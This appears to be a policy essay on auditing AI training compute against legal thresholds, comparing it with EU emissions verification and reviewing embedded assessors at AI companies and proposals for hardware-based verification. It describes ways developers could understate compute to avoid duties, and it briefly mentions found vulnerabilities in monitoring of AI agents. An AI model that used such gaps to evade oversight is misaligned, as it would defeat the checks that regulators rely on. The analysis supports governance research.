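Suppose also that the developer used another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. By the Commission's method, the total is 10.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final law, counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. Without the compute for synthetic data, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the Act's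 threshold of 10²⁶. An honest developer could therefore report a total above or below the threshold, depending on how it read the definition.

The Commission also lets developers leave out several kinds of compute:

- safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model
- experiments that help only because people learn from them
- failed attempts to generate synthetic data
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one (distillation)
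- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

An auditor would often need to know what happened after a run to decide whether it counts. A developer can leave out a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP experiment if researchers discard the model and keep only the lessons, but must include it if they use the experimental model as the starting point for the final one. To check this, the auditor would need a history of which model came from which, and probably interviews with the researchers. The paper mill's verifier doesn't need to know what happened to the paper, because burning coal produces the same CO2 however the paper turns out.

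The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must document their assumptions and uncertainties. This tolerance is much looser than the 2% or 5% materiality threshold for emissions, partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends. It matters little for a model far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but a model reported at about 7.7 × 10²⁴ or more could have crossed it.

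### What the law requires

None of the four main laws with compute thresholds sets up accredited auditors for training compute.

| Law | Threshold | Compute figure required? | Independent check of the figure required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No, but the Commission can request information |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Apparently not | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Apparently not | No |
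| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Not in the developer's public report on each model | No; the compulsory audit covers safety frameworks |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, which puts it in the "systemic risk" category. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Act also requires technical documentation that covers the computing resources used for training. The guidelines on how to estimate those resources are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

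The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore check a developer's compute figure itself, but the law does not require the Office to do so or the developer to hire a verifier.

Compute also determines when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on duties of its own. According to Slaughter and May, the usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. The company modifying the model may not know how much compute the original used, so the guidelines provide fallback thresholds. An auditor would face the same problem if the original developer refused to share its records.

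In the United States, the three state laws share a template, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). They start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

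The audit covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026), which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor may come across compute figures but has no stated duty to verify them. Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 2027. The agency decides what the statement must contain, so it could presumably ask for a compute figure.

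The engrossed bill shares some strengths and weaknesses with the EU ETS. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and people with experience in the safety of advanced models, but the section on audits doesn't require accreditation or rotation. No public body has the job of reading auditors' files and suspending auditors who do poor work.

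Companies can also avoid the audit altogether. A company that reports all its models as below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier developer under the Illinois definition, so it needs no auditor. The Dutch authority has the same problem with plants that stay outside the EU ETS.

### The outside assessors now at AI companies

AI companies have started to voluntarily let outside assessors in. These assessors examine risks and safety practices, and some see compute data, but they do not audit compute.

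On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models.

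Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and describe the important redactions, but outsiders still cannot check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Under the EU ETS, the authority can ask for the verifier's internal documentation, and the operator has no similar right to withhold evidence.

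In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's redaction rights are narrower here, because it cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

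Even these narrower rights could make it harder to publish a compute audit. The first formula requires the number of parameters, which is part of a model's architecture. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information among the things Anthropic can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. An assessor could perhaps still publish whether a model crossed a threshold.

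OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one set of terms in detail:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
- OpenAI must approve the staff beforehand. It pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no other payment.
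- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee receives the complete report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious gap in a compute audit, because a developer could train its largest model for its own use and release only smaller ones. The findings would go to the safety committee but not to any public authority.

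Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months under similarly limited access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction on employee statements matters for compute audits, because an auditor might learn only from a researcher that an experimental model became the starting point for a released one.

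OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of that promise. His criticism seems right, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms are still better than in June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of an evaluation by METR (2026).

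METR's planned study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is probably the closest of these projects to a compute audit. METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model and records of its practice attempts. A compute auditor would want many of the same records, but METR will use them to look for misbehaviour by the model.

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, so they avoid the main conflict of interest of EU verifiers and the Gujarat auditors. But they still depend on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes a strict assessor can decline the assessor's next request, much as an operator can replace a strict verifier. A legal right of access would fix this better than changing how assessors are paid.

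### Standards for AI auditors

Companies and assessors have proposed rules for this work, but not a system for licensing the people who do it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Such documentation would help readers judge how free an evaluator was but, unlike accreditation, would not establish whether the evaluator was competent.

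Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. It adapts many of its principles from auditing in other industries. The approach would suit audits of training compute well, because "we trained this model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP" is much more precise than most safety claims.

The European Commission plans to take into account that outside evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, and says the AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary. Accreditation already exists for a related kind of audit, the certification of companies' systems for managing AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifying bodies. But such a certificate covers a company's procedures and would not confirm how many operations the company used to train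 a model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, identifies a need for standardised ways to estimate training compute. It also discusses how to verify training runs that developers do and don't declare. A standard method would have to come before accreditation, because an accreditation body cannot judge whether an auditor followed the rules until there are rules on what to count.

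### Few companies to audit

The compute auditor's biggest advantage is having few companies to check. The EU ETS covers 8,704 installations, while probably no more than a few dozen companies worldwide train models above 10²⁵ FLOP. An authority could have every report checked thoroughly each year, instead of choosing 60 plants out of 330 as the Dutch authority does.

METR's assessment at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours of staff time, assuming a 40-hour week. It covered much more than compute, so an audit of compute alone should take less. Even at 1,100 hours each, auditing 30 companies every year would take 33,000 hours a year, or about 20 full-time staff.

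The small number also has drawbacks. Error rates based on 30 reports a year will not mean much, so researchers would learn about auditors' quality mainly from individual cases. Each auditor would also have few clients. For an auditor with three equally profitable clients, the chance of losing its accreditation would have to be 33% before refusing a bad report was more profitable than approving it, compared with 1.1% for a verifier with 90 clients.

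### Chips and electricity instead of fuel

Fuel purchases are a good check on emissions because nearly all the carbon in the coal the paper mill burns ends up as CO2. Chips and electricity put a similar upper limit on compute. If each of the 30,000 chips draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 79-day run uses about 80 gigawatt-hours. A developer that bought only half that electricity could not have done the run this way.

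The check is much weaker in the other direction, because the same chips can also serve customers or run experiments. If the developer has 300,000 chips, the training run takes up only about 2% of their available time in a year. An auditor who knew the company's total electricity use to within 5% could still miss a second run of the same size. To find it, the auditor would need to check what the chips were doing in job logs that the developer keeps itself.

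When developers rent their chips, auditors could use the cloud company's bills and usage records, which are independent of the developer, like a gas supplier's invoices. These records do not exist when a developer owns its data centres, although chip makers' sales records would still show roughly how much hardware it has.

Digital records have advantages over coal samples. A computer can log every job and count tokens exactly, and an auditor can read the number of parameters from the model file. An auditor could also rerun a short stretch of training between two saved versions of the model, which should catch invented logs but would not reveal a run the auditor doesn't know about.

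### Changing methods and secret figures

Burning a tonne of a given coal releases as much CO2 as it did in 2005, and verifiers have had years to get used to the EU's rules. AI training methods change much faster. Because of this, and because the methods vary widely, the Commission decided not to list everything that counts as training compute. It also warns that its list of exclusions may change.

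This makes a compute auditor's experience with last year's models less useful and gives developers more room to choose a favourable reading of the rules. Two competent auditors with the same logs could disagree about whether an experiment contributed to a model.

Secrecy makes these disagreements harder to settle. A plant's yearly emissions are public, so journalists and campaigners could question the Bulgarian coal plants' figures. If compute figures stay confidential, outsiders cannot do the same. The Illinois bill also lets developers stop auditors from copying or removing materials, and lets them redact the audit reports that state officials receive. These precautions may be justified to prevent theft, but they could leave auditors with no files of their own for someone else to check later.

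Confidentiality does not have to prevent public supervision. The Commission must by law protect the trade secrets it obtains under the AI Act. A regulator could read the full evidence in a secure room and publish only whether the audit was sound.

### A threshold instead of a price

An EU operator saves money on every tonne it leaves out of its emissions report. But under the compute laws, a developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gains nothing by reporting 4.5 × 10²⁶, because both figures are above every threshold. Most large developers therefore have little reason to falsify the exact number, and a 10% error usually has no legal effect, which makes the auditor's job much easier.

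The motive to underreport is much stronger just above a threshold, where a small reduction can remove a whole set of duties. A developer at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could call part of its training an experiment or leave out some synthetic data. It could also stay below the threshold legally, for example by distilling a smaller model from a large one, since the large model's training doesn't count. The Dutch companies that switched to boilers of less than 3 megawatts did something similar. Auditors should therefore spend the most time on models reported just below a threshold and on companies that have many chips but report no large models.

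These incentives would change if governments put a price or a cap on compute. Every FLOP could then matter, as every tonne of emissions does now, and a 30% tolerance would be far too loose.

### The skill of the public authority

The European evidence suggests that verification works best where a specialised authority reads the reports closely. For compute, one expert team could cover all the companies, whereas Germany had up to 250 local authorities for the EU ETS in 2014. But the team would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand training logs, and only a few people have ever managed a training run of this size.

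The AI Office is the most obvious candidate in Europe, and its enforcement powers are only four months old. It encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, so it could settle questions about which compute counts before a developer reports its figure. In Illinois, oversight falls to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. They could hire specialists, but until they do, they would struggle to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

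## Predictions for an accredited compute-audit regime

No law yet requires an accredited auditor to check a developer's training compute, so these predictions are for a hypothetical regime. In this regime, each of 20 AI developers must report the compute used to train its largest model every year. Each developer chooses and pays one of five accredited auditors to check its report. A public authority receives the reports and can choose to re-check them.

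This copies the EU ETS closely and is similar to an American proposal for safety audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would set national standards for independent audits of AI developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The largest developers would have to hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk (Weil, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

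| Prediction for the first five years | Confidence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the third year, at least 18 of the 20 reports arrive on time with an auditor's approval | 90% | Three or more late or unapproved reports in any of those years |
| The authority thoroughly re-checks fewer than five reports a year, unless the law makes it do more | 60% | Five or more re-checks from the original logs in most years, without a legal quota |
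| Until auditors share a template and counting rules, two auditors who check the same training run often list different problems | 80% | The same main problems on both lists in at least 16 of 20 double audits |
| At most one auditor loses any of its accreditation, even temporarily | 85% | Two or more suspensions, restrictions or withdrawals |
| Auditors adopt common procedures, but nobody publishes an error rate based on random re-checks | 80% | A published error rate from a random sample of approved reports |
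| Most disputes that change a figure by over 10% are about what to count | 75% | At least half of them turn out to be about arithmetic, missing logs or false data |

The confidence levels are subjective judgements. If the predictions were independent, the chance that all six came true would be about 22%, so at least one is probably wrong.

### The evidence for each prediction

**After the first two years, most developers' reports should be on time and approved.** In the EU's 2024 cycle, operators responsible for over 99% of emissions met their obligations on time, and authorities rejected about 0.4% of installations' reports. The prediction assumes that developers will also face a penalty for missing the deadline, and that they will settle most problems with the auditor before it signs. It excludes the first two years because new rules cause delays. A high approval rate will be weak evidence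 that the reports are accurate.

**A compute authority may re-check few audits.** None of the seven countries in the 2015 EU audit used verifiers' internal files to assess the verifiers' work, and in 2014 at least one authority checked no reports because it trusted the verifiers. Larkin and colleagues warned of a "risk of complacency" because most people involved thought the system was robust, so supervision could easily lose priority. The prediction assumes that a compute authority will also be short of qualified staff. But 14 European countries said they analysed every report in detail in 2024, and a compute authority would have only 20 reports to read. This prediction is therefore much less certain than the others.

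Compute auditors will probably differ in what they find and report. Before 2013, most Italian verification reports listed no problems while most British ones did, and some French verifiers left their findings out of the statements they sent to the authority. In Beijing, changing verifier could shift the result by an estimated six percentage points. The prediction rests on the assumption that compute auditors will also start without a shared manual and come from backgrounds as different as accounting and AI safety research.

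With 20 developers, double audits could test this affordably. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them share where their conclusions differ. If two of these organisations checked the same training run, their results would provide the necessary data.

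**Rare sanctions.** In 2024, at most three of the EU's 94 accredited verifiers, or about 3%, lost some or all of their accreditation. At the same yearly rate, five auditors over five years would have a 47% chance of no sanctions and a 36% chance of exactly one, so the chance of at most one is 83%. The European rate of sanctions for poor work may be lower, because some verifiers may have reduced their accreditation voluntarily. An accreditation body would probably also be more reluctant to suspend one of five auditors than one of 94. But a failed audit of a famous AI company would be hard for it to ignore.

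**Compute auditors will probably change their procedures well before anyone measures their error rate.** The EU's common rules of 2013 quickly led many verifiers to change how they planned and documented their work, but thirteen years later there is still no error rate for the EU ETS based on a random sample. The prediction assumes that a compute authority will likewise prefer to re-check whatever looks riskiest, and that nobody will make it publish the results. A legislature could easily prove it wrong by requiring a few random re-checks a year.

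The European evidence is weakest for the prediction that audits will face disputes over what to count. German states did disagree about what counted as one installation, but the large Dutch flare error was a simple arithmetic mistake. The prediction rests mostly on how unclear the rules for counting compute are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, including repeated calculations. Either figure could be honest, depending on whether repeated calculations count.

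Clearer rules would help, but they are hard to write. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists deciding which activities to count as one of the main challenges, and notes that the rules should not discourage responsible risk management. For example, if safety tests counted towards a threshold, a developer just below it would have a reason to run fewer of them. The prediction assumes that training methods will keep changing faster than regulators can decide what to count.

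### What 20 reports a year can show

A compute regulator would learn slowly from the regime's own record how reliable its audits are. Suppose each of the 20 reports in a year has a 5% chance of being materially wrong despite the auditor's approval. Even this rather poor regime would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of a year with no wrong approvals.

The authority also won't discover every wrong approval. If its re-checks catch 30% of wrong approvals, each report has a 1.5% chance (5% × 30%) of leading to a discovery. The chance of discovering nothing is then 74% in one year (0.985²⁰) and 22% over five years (0.985¹⁰⁰). So the authority could go five years without discovering a wrong approval even if auditors made an average of one a year.

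A much better regime than this one, in which only 1% of reports are wrongly approved, would have a 74% chance of going five years without a discovery under the same re-checks. Five such years would be useful evidence that a regime is the better one, but far from proof, because somebody who at first thought the two equally likely should then be only about 77% confident that they were looking at the better one.

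If re-checks catch 30% of errors, ruling out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence would take about 200 reports in which no error is found. At 20 reports a year, that would take ten years, and by then developers might train models quite differently. If re-checks caught every error, 59 reports, or about three years, would be enough. A country with 330 reports a year, like the Netherlands, would need much less time. If 5% of its reports had errors and re-checks caught 30% of them, the chance of finding none in a year would be less than 1%.

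All these figures assume that errors in different reports are independent. They often won't be, since a developer that leaves out a data centre one year will probably leave it out the next. The table shows how much this matters.

| Assumption | Chance of no discovery in one year | Chance of no discovery in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors, re-checks catch all of them | 36% | 0.6% |
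| Independent errors, re-checks catch 30% | 74% | 22% |
| The same developers are wrong every year, and each re-check has a new 30% chance | 74% | 43% |
| The same developers are wrong every year, and re-checks miss the same errors every time | 74% | 74% |

In the last row, four more years of audits add nothing. One error can also affect many developers at once. If an auditor with eight clients misreads the rule on synthetic data, it may wrongly approve eight reports in the same year. When errors cluster like this, clean years are more common for the same average error rate, so the authority can infer even less from a clean year.

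The authority could measure auditors' detection rate faster by planting errors. It could copy a developer's training logs, delete one large job, and give the altered files to an auditor as if they were real. After 40 such tests, it would know the detection rate for this kind of error to within about 15 percentage points. The tests would need the developer's cooperation and would not work if the auditor recognised them. They also could not show how often auditors miss a run that appears in no log.

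### Who should do the checking

In 2025 and 2026, writers proposed several ways to organise audits of AI companies. Most of these proposals are about safety in general, so their arguments apply only partly to compute audits.

The case for private accredited auditors rests on skill and speed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely on companies to assess themselves, or entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise. They propose accreditation and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. They also estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, so good auditors would be scarce at first.

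Weil objects that developers will shop for a lenient auditor, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil thinks licensing the auditors doesn't solve this, because a government able to police them would have much less reason to outsource the work. This is a strong argument about safety audits, which require difficult judgements about whether a model is dangerous, but a weaker one about compute audits, because a small public team could redo the calculation.

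Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by misjudging it. A wrong compute figure does not by itself cost an insurer anything, but Weil suggests that training compute could help determine the premium, which would give the insurer a reason to check the figure. American insurers already do something similar for workers' compensation, basing the premium on estimated payroll and comparing that estimate with the actual payroll at the end of the year.

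A public inspectorate would have no clients to lose and could have a legal right to enter developers' premises. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that governments already supervise industries where companies know more than the regulator, such as aviation and nuclear power. About 13 full-time staff could audit 20 developers, even if each audit took 1,100 hours.

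The difficulty would be hiring the auditors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution, public or private, has evaluated the most advanced models at scale. A possible compromise is a private industry body under government supervision, like FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Lawfare describes a proposal of this kind that the US Treasury Secretary helped develop. Such a body might more easily match the industry's salaries, but the companies it supervised could gain too much influence over it.

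A third group of proposals would keep private auditors but change who hires them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Its example is a contribution of 0.05% of each company's investment in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. At an assumed $300 an hour, auditing the compute of all 20 developers would cost under $7 million a year, so one company's contribution could pay for all the audits.

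This proposal has the best experimental support, because the Gujarat reform also assigned auditors and paid them from a central fund. However, a fund without re-checks might achieve much less. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on alternative payment models too limited to recommend any of them yet.

Embedded assessors would be best placed to find out which experiments fed into a model, because they could talk to the researchers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have the same access as employees who do similar work. It suggests that assessors could eventually also check any commitments to slow down AI development.

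Early results from outside reviews of AI companies are promising but limited. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. At OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident on site for six days. They could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

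*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The social ties may matter less than they seem, since factory auditors who had visited before recorded only 4% fewer violations. METR's lack of a right to stay is a more serious problem. Leicht's proposal in *Send Them In*, that the US government secure outside evaluators' access to the companies, would largely solve it.

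Technical measurement could reduce the need to trust either developers or auditors. Chips could issue signed records of the computing they do, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes. A developer could then combine these records to show that it had not trained a model above a threshold (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the underlying method, which is to measure how much computing a group of data centres did and check whether the declared uses account for nearly all of it. This is probably the best way to find a training run that the developer did not declare at all.

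But the technology isn't ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, and one version would require special hardware in each data centre. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) writes that checking whether training stays below a FLOP limit is arguably harder than checking that chips only run existing models. Even a perfect measurement of how many operations the chips performed would not show whether an experiment contributed to the final model.

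Other proposals would start with ordinary records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's task into checking that the visible compute was used as claimed and checking that no compute is hidden.

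Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be impressive for measuring a company's overall use of compute, but it is far too large an error to rule out a secret training run. If a large run takes up about 2% of a developer's yearly capacity, three such runs could fit within the error.

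Cloud companies could report instead of developers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's compute from billing and usage records, and report it twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. This may be the closest published proposal to an accredited compute audit. A cloud company usually has less reason than its customer to understate the figure, but the method does not work for developers with their own data centres.

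These designs can be combined. A common fund could pay accredited auditors, who could work inside the company and use signed measurements from its chips. The European evidence suggests that having someone outside this arrangement re-check a random share of the results matters at least as much as the choice of design, and any of the designs could omit this step.

### Objections to the comparison

Much of the worst European evidence predates the common rules of 2013, including the missing French findings and the case of the Italian plant that changed its verifier. The prediction about different findings depends heavily on this older evidence. The other predictions rest more on later evidence, including the 2014 interviews and the 2024 statistics. The Bulgarian coal plants also reported their suspicious emission factors between 2018 and 2020, under the new rules.

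The older evidence may still be relevant to compute because the first compute auditors, like the early EU ETS verifiers, would start without detailed common rules unless governments agreed on them beforehand.

A more fundamental objection is that emissions are a poor analogue for compute. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Brundage and colleagues add that compute used in the first stage of training has become a poorer guide to a model's capability, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning and on giving models more compute during use. Legislators might therefore abandon compute thresholds before a regime has run for five years, which would leave most of the predictions untested.

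The objection is right about technical matters. The Dutch finding that known errors add up to only about 0.03% of emissions does not show how accurate compute figures will be. But most of the predictions are about how auditors, clients and authorities behave. Auditors of Indian factories' pollution were also lenient when the factories chose and paid them, so leniency is not limited to carbon markets. It could be less of a problem for compute, where small errors usually have no legal effect.

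The best objection to these predictions is that a few famous companies should be much easier to audit than thousands of factories. One expert team could re-check every report, and employees or competitors might expose a false one. The non-profit assessors now working at AI companies may also be stricter than verifiers who compete on price. If a government funded such a team from the start, the predictions about re-checks and published error rates would probably both be wrong.

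Outside attention is not enough by itself, though. In Bulgaria, publicity led to no known sanction against the verifier, and outsiders would have even less information if compute figures stayed secret. Losing a client would also be costly for an auditor that had so few.
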